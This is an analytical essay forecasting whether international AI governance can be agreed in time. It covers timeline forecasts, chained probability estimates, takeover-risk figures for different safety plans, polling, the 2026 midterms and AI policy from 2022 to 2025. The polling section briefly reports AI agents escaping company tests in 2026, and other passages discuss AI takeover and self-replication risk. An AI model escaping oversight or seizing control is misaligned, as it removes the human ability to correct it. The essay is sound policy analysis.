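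In 2023 even that might have seemed soon enough. The Bristol report used a review of forecasts with a median date of 2045 for transformative AI, roughly AI that speeds up economic growth as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The AI Futures Project's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), leaves far less time. Published in November 2026, it predicted that AI good enough for a company to prefer it to the world's best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. It gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything would arrive before 2028. If either milestone marks $N$, even the fast negotiation would probably finish too late.

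This forecast had changed a great deal in three months. In August Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, gave only even odds of reaching the first milestone before 2029. Then METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Under Kokotajlo's model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. Governments that had planned negotiations around the August forecast would have had about a year less to negotiate than they expected, with the talks barely begun.

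Lifland and colleagues therefore want the whole industry to pause first and governments to make an international agreement afterwards. A pause would push $N$ back and needs the consent of far fewer people than a treaty does.

### Do the steps support the 40%?

The Bristol report concludes that there is "at least a 40% chance" of having enough time to put CHARTS in place before it stops being useful. It doesn't show how it got this number, and says in a footnote that it has left out the explanation its view of AI timelines needs. But readers can roughly reconstruct the number from the report's other estimates.

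The report describes three ways in which CHARTS could become useless. AI might stop needing large numbers of chips, it might take political control, or the economy might come to depend on it so completely that governments could no longer restrain it. The report considers this dependence 60 to 80% likely, and expects it about two years before transformative AI. For inspections in mid-2031 to be in time, then, transformative AI should not arrive before mid-2033. The review of forecasts gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025 and 50% by 2045. A straight line between those points gives 27% by mid-2033, so the chance of enough time is about 73%. Multiplying by the 60% chance of awareness by 2026 gives

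$$0.60 \times 0.73 \approx 0.44.$$

The stated steps support a figure of about 40% if 2045 is a sensible median. Saying "at least" 40% is also reasonable, because leaders who became alarmed in 2028 or 2030 might still have had time.

However, this is only the chance that there would be *time* for an agreement, and governments with plenty of time may never sign one. Including Guest's 40% chance of serious talks brings the result down to about 18%. Even this is generous, because Guest assumed that the public was alarmed too. The Bristol report considered only elites, for lack of good evidence about the public, but still used the four-year estimate that Guest had made for a world in which the public was worried.

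The AI Futures Project's dates give a very different answer. If transformative AI has about an even chance of arriving before 2028, the point two years before its arrival is roughly now, and the agreement may already be too late by the report's test. Almost all of the disagreement comes from the value of $N$.

### How errors build up along the chain

As in Muehlhauser's three-step case for hope, the probabilities in a chain multiply, so small errors in the steps become large errors in the total. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, a post on the EA Forum, makes this point about Google's safety plan of April 2025, which depends on at least eight conditions. If eight conditions were independent and each 90% likely, the probability that all would hold is 43%. At 80% each, it falls to 17%. Few people could say whether a political event five years away is 80% or 90% likely.

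But the steps are rarely independent. A frightening accident could worry leaders, persuade China to negotiate and shorten the talks. A forecaster who estimates each step as if the others had not happened, and then multiplies, will make success look too unlikely. Guest avoided this error in his 40% estimate by asking how likely talks with China would be if the United States and its allies had already agreed on their aims. The product also leaves out other routes to success, as it did in Muehlhauser's case. For example, the United States and China might each restrict training for their own reasons, without signing anything.

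Leaving out a step has the opposite effect, as with the Bristol report's 40%. Borrowing a number is also risky. The report took its four-year figure from Guest, so it provides no independent support for that figure, and any mistake in his reference classes carries over to the report.

Delays add instead of multiplying, which makes forecasting easier. If one step takes longer than expected and another goes faster, the errors partly cancel. They won't cancel if they share a cause, though. For example, distrust between the United States and China would lengthen the negotiations, delay entry into force and make inspections harder to arrange.

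More detail does not necessarily make a forecast more accurate either. A reader of a forecasting competition in 2020 quoted a study of eight expert horse-racing handicappers, who predicted races using 5, 10, 20 or 40 facts about the horses' past performance. On average they were no more accurate with 40 facts than with 5, but they were more confident. Carefully estimating many steps may likewise make the people who produce and read a forecast more confident in it without making it more accurate.

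### When would AI researchers agree?

In a competition, Ought, a research organisation, asked when a majority of top researchers working towards AGI would agree with safety concerns. Rohin Shah had chosen the question because he thought that companies would adopt a costly safety measure only if their senior researchers believed it was necessary, and that governments would probably defer to prestigious experts too.

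"Agree with safety concerns" could mean almost anything, so Shah defined it with an imaginary survey. Each year he would talk to the 1,000 best-paid AI researchers in industry and the 1,000 most cited in universities, and then answer three questions about each:

1. Is this person's work related to AGI?
2. Does this person broadly understand the safety community's main concerns?
3. Does this person agree that at least one of them is still unsolved, and that nobody should build superintelligent AGI until it is solved?

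The event happens in the first year when at least half of the researchers with a yes to the first question also have a yes to the other two. To count as understanding the concerns, a researcher would need to know, for example, that an AI may find ways to score well on its stated goal without doing what its designers wanted. This definition is much more precise than Guest's risk awareness moment, for which nobody has specified which officials must be worried or how worried they must be.

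Shah built his first forecast from a chain of estimates in about half an hour. He expected AI with roughly human-level reasoning in about 20 years, with significant warning shots a few years earlier. He estimated that concern would then take one to ten years to spread through the field. He also allowed for the chance that no warning shot would come, or that researchers would ignore it. This gave him about a 35% chance of a majority within 20 years, 30% between then and 2100, and 35% after 2100 or never. He put 0.1% on a majority existing already.

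One reader then told Shah that 0.1% was far more certainty than he could justify, and Shah agreed. Another thought that most people working on AGI already knew the basic concerns, and that anyone who recognised a problem would readily agree to solve it first. Shah changed his view slightly, partly because the reader knew more AGI researchers than he did. A third reader, Jacob Pfau, went through the 20 most cited AI researchers and suggested that prominent people are more likely to have read about safety because others keep asking them about it. Shah had not considered that, but he doubted it mattered much.

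Ethan Perez argued for a later forecast. He said that safety concerns came naturally to people who train AI by trial and error, because they often see it exploit a badly chosen goal, but not to people who work on language. Among the 100 most cited language researchers, he recognised only one as probably sympathetic to these concerns. Shah called this an important point and lowered his forecast for the next five to ten years. He disagreed that the whole forecast should move five years later, because he expected that people would see more clearly over time which kinds of research led to AGI.

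The estimate from a simple base rate depended heavily on the starting year. Under Laplace's rule of succession, something that has not happened in $n$ years has a $1/(n+2)$ chance of happening in the next year. One reader suggested starting from 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI, which gives a chance of about 1.5% for the following year. Shah replied that one could just as well start in 2014, the year of the first real attempt to reach AI researchers, the book *Superintelligence*, which raises the chance to 12.5%.

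In the end, Shah raised his estimate of the chance that a majority already agreed from 0.1% to 3%, and of the chance that a majority would agree only after 2100 or never from 35% to 40%. Ought described the new forecast as a bit more optimistic. That is true of the near term, but the estimated chance of a majority agreeing by 2100 fell from 65% to 60%.

Perez won the prize for predicting Shah's final forecast most accurately. He assumed that Shah would not change his mind much, and adjusted his prediction for each period by the number and popularity of the comments arguing about it. This was a good way to predict Shah, but we can learn little from it about AI researchers. The comments were more useful than the contest because they showed which assumptions Shah would give up when challenged.

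### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

More recent forecasters mostly estimate whole scenarios instead of single steps. Greenblatt estimated a probability and a risk of AI takeover for each of the plans described earlier, which are for different levels of political will. Charbel Raphael, who criticised the estimates, set them out in a table like this one.

| Plan | Who makes the main effort | Probability | Risk of AI takeover |
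|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 5% | 7% |
| B | The US government | 10% | 13% |
| C | A leading AI company | 25% | 20% |
| D | A small team inside a company | 45% | 45% |
| E | Almost nobody | 15% | 75% |

Weighting each risk by its probability gives a total of about 38%, more than half of it from Plan D. Raphael objected that Plan B would not really provide one to three years for safety work if China kept racing, and a rough estimate he got from Anthropic's Claude doubled the risk under Plan B to 27%. That change alone would raise the total by less than two percentage points, while moving ten points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower it by almost four. On Greenblatt's numbers, whether governments and companies make a serious effort at all matters much more than exactly how well Plan B would work.

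Greenblatt came second among 413 entries in a contest to forecast AI in 2025, according to Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Still, forecasting a year of AI progress is quite different from forecasting whether rival governments will cooperate.

The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, describes a similar Plan A, in which the United States and China make a verified deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a July interview with Kokotajlo, report that the group puts the chance of this or something like it happening at 5 to 20%. Unlike Guest's 40%, this estimate does not assume that leaders and the public are already alarmed, so the two are closer than they look. There had been some movement towards the first step by July, when GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree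 On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) argued that the major powers were beginning to agree about AI's most catastrophic risks, even as they competed over chips.

The interview discusses an American president facing the decision in 2028 or 2029. That timing fit Kokotajlo's forecast at the time, that AI research would be fully automated around the end of 2028. A decision then would be too late under the dates his group published in November.

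Kokotajlo also doubts that a deal would look like the treaties in Guest's reference classes. He compares it to the wartime cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress builds largely on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. The first stage would then need no negotiations, which are the slowest step in Guest's chain. National rules in the historical cases took a median of about two years, so at that pace a warning in mid-2026 would be followed by a law in mid-2028.

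## What opinion polls show, and whether opinion moves policy

Political elites may act on AI risk sooner if the public is alarmed too. By late 2026, most Americans were telling pollsters they were worried about AI, and large majorities supported strict rules. But people can worry about AI without giving it much weight when they vote, and governments don't always do what most voters want.

### How concern has changed

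The best evidence of a change in opinion comes from polls that repeat a question. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, calculates that concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one in 2021. By June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults, the ratio was more than five to one, and only 9% were more excited than concerned.

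Quinnipiac University asks whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55% expected more harm, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Gallup (2026) has also repeatedly asked whether people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. That trust fell slightly in 2026 but was still higher than in 2023 and 2024.

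| Repeated question | Pollster | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew | 37% (November 2021), 38% (December 2022), 52% (August 2023), 52% (June 2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | Quinnipiac | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly | Gallup | 31% (2025), 27% (2026) |

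On Pew's question, the whole rise in concern came in the months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. AI improved enormously over the next three years, but the share of people who were mainly concerned ended up where it had been in 2023. The middle answer, which 37% chose in 2026, may hide some movement, because someone who had become both more worried and more impressed would still choose it. Quinnipiac's question has no middle answer, and responses to it did show a rise in concern in 2025.

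Quinnipiac's last two polls came before and after AI agents broke out of company tests in the summer of 2026, and the share expecting more harm than good barely changed between them. Two other polls, also taken before and after that summer, found similar shares who thought AI was moving too quickly. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that in February 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace about right, 2% thought it too slow and 16% were unsure. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in a late-September AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow.

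The escapes therefore seem to have had little effect on these broad attitudes, which fits Lambert's impression that people didn't know what to make of the Hugging Face incident. However, YouGov headlined its September results *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). A question about daily life could also miss a growing fear of catastrophe, since someone may expect AI to be useful at work and still worry that it will escape human control.

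### What the answers mean

In September, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, for the widely quoted total of 73%. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all.

Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe AI could threaten humanity's survival. That reading is reasonable, but the claim is weak, because someone who put the chance at 1% might well be "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen. In the same poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing it on their own. So the 73% includes many people whose main fear is misuse, and they may want different rules from people who fear loss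 of control.

Support for stopping AI depends heavily on the alternatives pollsters offer. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two thirds of American adults favoured an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe. In September 2026 the firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal in Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and more than two thirds agreed with it, according to Common Dreams. Quinnipiac offered four options that month instead of one. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it.

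These results are compatible, because someone who prefers a slowdown may still support a pause when it is the only proposal offered. Together they suggest that about three quarters of Americans want AI companies to go more slowly, but they don't show that most would choose a halt over milder measures.

People also agree more readily when a measure seems to have no downside. In *The AI Safety Majority*, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters to agree or disagree with statements about controlling AI, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Few people would object to an off switch, and survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. Quinnipiac also found 86% support for requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", which is better evidence because the question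 included a downside.

In a Fox News poll from December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred careful development of AI, even when the alternative was rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Two in ten preferred rapid progress. The same voters were divided on who should oversee AI, with 28% choosing the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. A politician who opposes a federal law can therefore accurately say that most voters have not asked Congress to write one.

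How pollsters recruit people also matters. Roser's comparison of five surveys left out panels that anyone can join, because their results can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew got 3% when it put the question to a randomly recruited panel. All five surveys used random samples and found more negative than positive views of AI, but the margins varied widely. Pew, which offered a middle answer, found 52% negative and 9% positive, while Quinnipiac's March poll, which did not, found 55% negative and 34% positive.

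### Parties and countries

These polls give some support to Wei Dai's worry that AI risk would become a partisan issue. In early summer, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. YouGov also found in September that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

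On Pew's question in June, the parties were only seven points apart. The gap may have widened over the summer, or the pollsters' methods may explain part of the difference between Pew's result and YouGov's, since people can sign up for YouGov's panel. The gap also depends on the policy. It was five points on the AI Policy Institute's question about an off switch, and AP-NORC found that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority.

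Neither party has clearly won the public's trust on AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 42% of registered voters thought the Democrats would handle AI better, while 29% chose the Republicans. AP-NORC found 23% for the Democrats, 21% for the Republicans and 39% for neither. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when voters volunteered it, which probably led some undecided voters to pick a party.

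Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). People tended to be more fearful in rich countries where many use AI every day, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Experience with AI evidently doesn't always calm people. Still, public pressure for strict rules in the United States may not have a counterpart in most other countries.

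### Concern is not salience

*Salience* is how high an issue ranks among people's concerns, which is different from whether they say they are worried about it when asked. Quinnipiac's September poll found that 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. However, hardly any of those voters were choosing mainly on AI, which gives politicians less reason to act on that preference.

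*Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), written for the AI policy newsletter Transformer just before the midterm elections of November 2026, collected polls in which few voters named AI as the top issue. When The New York Times and Siena let voters name any issue as the most important for their vote, less than 0.5% named AI or data centres, while 22% named the economy, the most common answer. AI's share was higher in battleground states but still under 1%. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% picked AI as the most important problem facing the country.

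Polls that ask about one issue at a time don't show how low a priority AI is for voters, because respondents don't have to weigh it against other concerns. A voter may be very concerned about human survival, want independent safety standards, and still choose a candidate because of grocery prices. The concern may still be sincere, since people may think the danger is real but distant, or see no difference between the candidates on it.

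AI had nevertheless become more important to voters since the previous election, when it affected almost nobody's vote. Hashim and colleagues point out that it ranked above crime, gun policy and racism in the battleground poll, and above education in the Reuters poll.

### How far AI decided votes in 2026

The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that in the Associated Press's survey of about 80,000 voters, about four in ten named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. This leaves about three in ten for all other issues combined.

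Data centres mattered more to voters than AI risk did. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. This is consistent with the tiny shares in the October polls, because a voter can have many major factors but only one most important issue. CBS also found that large majorities, including most Republicans, opposed a data centre in their community.

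CBS concluded that this opposition helped the Democrats, because most people who opposed data centres voted for them. That inference is weak, because when a large majority opposes something and the Democrats win easily, most opponents will probably have voted Democratic whether or not the issue affected their vote. A better test would be how many voters switched parties because of data centres.

Local ballots provide clearer evidence because they concerned only data centres. In *A generative election*, Merchant (2026) counts 41 measures across the country, and all but one went against data centres. But voters can reject a data centre because of electricity bills, noise, water or tax breaks. If fear of extreme harm played no part in a vote, it is not a societal response in the sense used here, even if it slows AI down.

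Campaigns behaved as though the issue could move some votes. Hashim and colleagues report that the Democrats' congressional campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in its suggested messages for almost half of the key battleground races. Technology and AI ranked sixth by spending among Democratic advertising topics. Most of this advertising was about tax breaks and corporate power, though one advertisement in Montana featured Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. Campaigns test their messages and pay for airtime, so their choices are some evidence of what they think works, though they can be wrong.

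Even a small group of voters can matter if they vote only on AI. If 1% of voters switch from one candidate to the other because of AI, the first loses a point and the second gains one, so the margin moves by two points, which would decide a close race. Voters who would have chosen the same candidate anyway don't add to this effect. Brad Carson, who leads a network of political committees for AI safety, argues that campaigns win by combining such groups of intense voters. Gun control and abortion have had that kind of influence without being a top issue for most people.

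Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape key races and that well-funded pro-AI committees struggled to turn their spending into victories. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged after the vote that AI had decided people's choices only in some local races and ballot measures, although the result made strong legislation more likely. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) add in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that AI probably touched on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and anger about corruption. The polls fit Hashim's judgment best, but they don't show how many voters who named the economy were partly thinking of AI and their jobs.

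### Does policy follow opinion?

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known study of whether public opinion moves policy in the United States. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in national policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. They estimated each proposal's support among people with middle incomes and among people with incomes around the 90th percentile, and recorded which powerful interest groups were for or against it.

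Gilens and Page found that the views of middle-income people, considered alone, predicted policy moderately well. But once the researchers controlled for the views of affluent people and interest groups, the influence of average citizens was "near-zero". By contrast, a proposal passed about 18% of the time when one in five affluent people supported it, and about 45% of the time when four in five did.

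Rich and middle-income Americans usually want the same policies, which makes it hard to tell which group the government is listening to. Only the proposals they disagree on provide evidence. *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, found that majorities of the two groups took opposite sides on just 185 of the 1,779 proposals. The rich got their way on 53% of these and the middle on 47%.

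Omar Bashir (2015) argued that the original method could badly underestimate the influence of average citizens. Peter Enns (2015) found that even where middle-income and richer people differed in their levels of support, policy ended up about where middle-income people wanted it. Gilens replied that people don't have influence if they get what they want only because richer people want it too. He is right about the meaning of influence, but a forecaster mostly needs to know what will pass. The criticism makes it unsafe to assume that public opinion is irrelevant, while the finding that interest groups matter has held up better. That finding implies that AI regulation is less likely to pass as long as the industry opposes it.

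Another result of Gilens and Page's is more useful for forecasting and depends less on who was influencing whom. American government rarely changes anything. Proposals with narrow majority support became policy about 30% of the time, and those with about 80% support only about 43% of the time. A forecaster could take 43% as a first estimate of the chance that the independent safety standards in Quinnipiac's poll become policy by late 2030. If the chance were the same every year, it would be

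$$1 - (1 - 0.43)^{1/4} \approx 0.13$$

a year, or about 25% within two years. Someone who expects the decisive AI systems in 2027 or 2028 should therefore find the polls less reassuring than someone who expects them in the late 2030s.

The estimate needs adjusting for salience. In his review *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003), Paul Burstein concluded that opinion substantially affects policy, and more so when an issue is salient. Because voters rank AI near the bottom of their concerns, a legislator who ignores the 86% risks little at the next election, while one who angers a rich industry may face a well-funded opponent. A shocking accident could quickly raise AI's salience and change this, even if the share of worried people stayed the same. A forecaster expecting public pressure should therefore watch the "most important problem" questions more closely than the headline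 figures on concern.

### China

American studies are weak evidence about China, where voters cannot remove the government. Its leaders still follow public opinion, particularly online, because their claim to rule rests largely on living standards rather than elections. Public anger about jobs or fraud might therefore lead to rules on AI, but there is little sign of it. In a 2021 survey by the Lloyd's Register Foundation, 56% of Chinese respondents thought AI was beneficial and 13% thought it was harmful. The question did not mention extinction, and the survey predates ChatGPT.

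Good polling on how Chinese people see catastrophic AI risk is scarce, and people in an authoritarian state may not answer frankly. The views of officials and their scientific advisers are a better guide to what the Chinese government will do. American polls might help to forecast whether the US government offers a treaty, but not whether the Chinese government accepts it.

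## How governments responded from 2022 to 2025

The three years after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 are the first period long enough to compare forecasts of how governments would respond to AI with what they did. ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023 (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*). Governments took up AI safety within a year of its release, but by early 2025 several were backing away from it.

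### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

People who were already worried about AI acted first. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter has 31,810 signatures, but no leading laboratory paused. On 30 May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that Meta's leaders did not sign.

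Between the two statements, a US Senate subcommittee held the first of several planned hearings on rules for AI. The transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), begins with Senator Richard Blumenthal playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, said they could not have held the hearing a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". Dick Durbin was unsure that the Senate could keep up. He said its founders had designed it to slow things down, and that the committee had only just approved bills on online child abuse, after a delay of almost two decades.

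President Biden did not wait for Congress. His executive order of 30 October 2023, printed in the Federal Register (2023), told the Commerce Department to make companies report on any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. They had to describe how they protected the model from theft and what their safety tests had found, including whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or could copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. The smallest such cluster could perform $10^{20}$ operations a second, so at full speed it would need

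$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{20}} = 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 12 \text{ days}$$

to train a model that the order covered. The government would therefore learn about both the models and the places where companies could build them, but the order gave it no power to stop a training run.

Two days later Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain also opened the first AI safety institute, a government team that tests new models. According to the UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, its remit included the "unlikely but extreme" risk of humanity losing control of AI completely. The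 United States launched its own the same month.

The table gives each step's lag from the release of ChatGPT.

| Step | Date | Lag | Situation at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's "deep synthesis" rules | 25 November 2022 | 5 days *before* | In force |
| Pause letter | 22 March 2023 | 4 months | No leading laboratory had paused |
| Senate hearing | 16 May 2023 | 5½ months | No comprehensive federal law |
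| Extinction statement | 30 May 2023 | 6 months | Signatories still building larger models |
| China's generative AI measures | 10 July 2023 | 7 months | In force |
| Biden's executive order | 30 October 2023 | 11 months | Revoked |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 11 months | Later summit had turned to other aims |
| UK AI Safety Institute | 2 November 2023 | 11 months | Working under a new name |
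| Political deal on EU rules for general-purpose models | 8 December 2023 | 12 months | Duties in force, fines not yet possible |

Governments responded fairly quickly compared with the historical cases, where national rules took a median of about two years. But as after Chernobyl, the quickest international agreement required little, since the Bletchley Declaration was not binding. The EU law's duties, the strictest in the table, took much longer to start applying than to be agreed.

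### How much of this was ChatGPT's doing?

*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the launch of ChatGPT as a media event that drew public attention to AI and invited debate about its place in society. In Kingdon's terms, the launch opened a policy window without a harmful accident having to happen first.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, which halved the gap between the parties. The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be bad rose from 35% to 55%.

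Hatz and colleagues don't claim to separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of other events that year, including the release of GPT-4 and the pause letter. The officials' fears were also mostly familiar ones. Up to 2050, 83% expected more surveillance and 69% expected more misinformation. Someone with those fears may want AI regulated without having thought about extinction.

China is the best evidence that governments would have regulated AI even without ChatGPT. It finalized its rules on deep synthesis, meaning text, images and sound generated by AI, five days before ChatGPT came out. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, follows these rules and an earlier set on recommendation algorithms back to 2017, when the Communist Party began to worry about a popular news app that chose stories by algorithm. Soon afterwards, the Party began to worry about deepfakes too.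 In 2020, a magazine article about the dangers that delivery apps created for their riders caused an outcry, and within a year a draft of the algorithm rules included protections for workers.

ChatGPT then sped up Chinese regulation. Regulators decided that their new rules were inadequate and published another draft in April 2023. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, says it covered almost the same ground, with more emphasis on text and training data. The draft would have required everything a chatbot produced to be "true and accurate", which may be impossible. The final version, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), came three months later and was much looser. All these rules were mainly meant to control information, so they are weak evidence of how China would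 respond to a risk of catastrophe.

In Europe, preparation mattered more. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and had no good way to handle a model with thousands of uses. Uuk (2026) recalls in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the Future of Life Institute and others pointed this out in August 2021. Uuk works for the institute and helped shape the provisions, so he has an interest in this version of events. But the dates support him, since Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reported that member states were discussing a French text on such systems in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT.

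*Byte by byte* (2023), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, recounts that in late 2022 EU member states proposed extending only some of the requirements for high-risk AI to general-purpose systems. The European Parliament added a separate regime for the underlying models in June 2023, when ChatGPT was widely known. Without ChatGPT, Europe would probably still have had some rule on general-purpose AI, but a weaker one. The Commission's power to fine developers arrived 44 months after ChatGPT's release and five years after the warning of August 2021.

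In Sweden, too, academics led the debate on AI while politicians stayed fairly quiet, according to a preliminary finding in *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024). The study covers opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onwards.

Most of the American activity looks like the ordinary regulation of a new technology. Hatz and colleagues report that the number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, and that state legislators introduced 191, of which 14 became law. The state laws covered issues such as police use of AI and faked political advertisements. Blumenthal, too, talked mainly about familiar harms. He regretted that Congress had failed to regulate social media in time, and his "biggest nightmare" about AI was the loss of millions of jobs. Only a few steps are hard to explain without fear of extreme harm: the Bletchley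 summit, the safety institutes, the reporting rules in Biden's order and the EU's extra duties for the most capable models. People worried about catastrophe had also been preparing for these steps the longest.

### The reversal

The first sign of retreat came in autumn 2023, when France, which had pushed for rules on general-purpose AI in 2022, joined Germany and Italy in asking for voluntary self-regulation instead. The European Parliament refused, and negotiators reached an agreement that December after a 36-hour session.

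California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and be able to shut those models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, 22 months after ChatGPT's release. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after it was issued. NIST, the American standards agency, records the revocation on its web page *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*.

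Three weeks later France hosted the successor to the Bletchley summit. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, describes the change in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. The organisers moved discussion of the new international report on AI safety to a back room, and companies presented their safety plans in hotels elsewhere in the city. The opening speaker dismissed existential risk as science fiction, and Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had not come to talk about AI safety. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the final statement. Britain complained that it contained too little about national security, so its refusal is weak evidence that it had lost interest in the danger. Ó hÉigeartaigh admits that he and many colleagues had underestimated how fast priorities were changing.

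Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, found a shift away from safety in the G7, Britain, the United States and the European Union. The G7, a group of large, rich democracies, wrote a code of conduct in 2023 that asked developers to test whether their models could replicate themselves, but the statement on AI from its June 2025 summit does not contain the word "safety". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute. The European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI, and the US Congress considered banning most state AI laws without replacing them.

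But some of the slower work carried on. About fifty companies asked the EU to "stop the clock" on its AI Act, according to ActuIA's *New Milestone for the AI Act*, but the duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 as planned. Developers of the most capable models now had to test them for dangerous behaviour, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Most big developers signed a code of practice that explains how to comply, though Meta refused and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The European Commission could not enforce these duties for another year. According to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, an amending law, the AI Omnibus, later postponed the act's rules on high-risk uses to December 2027. It did not postpone the rules on models.

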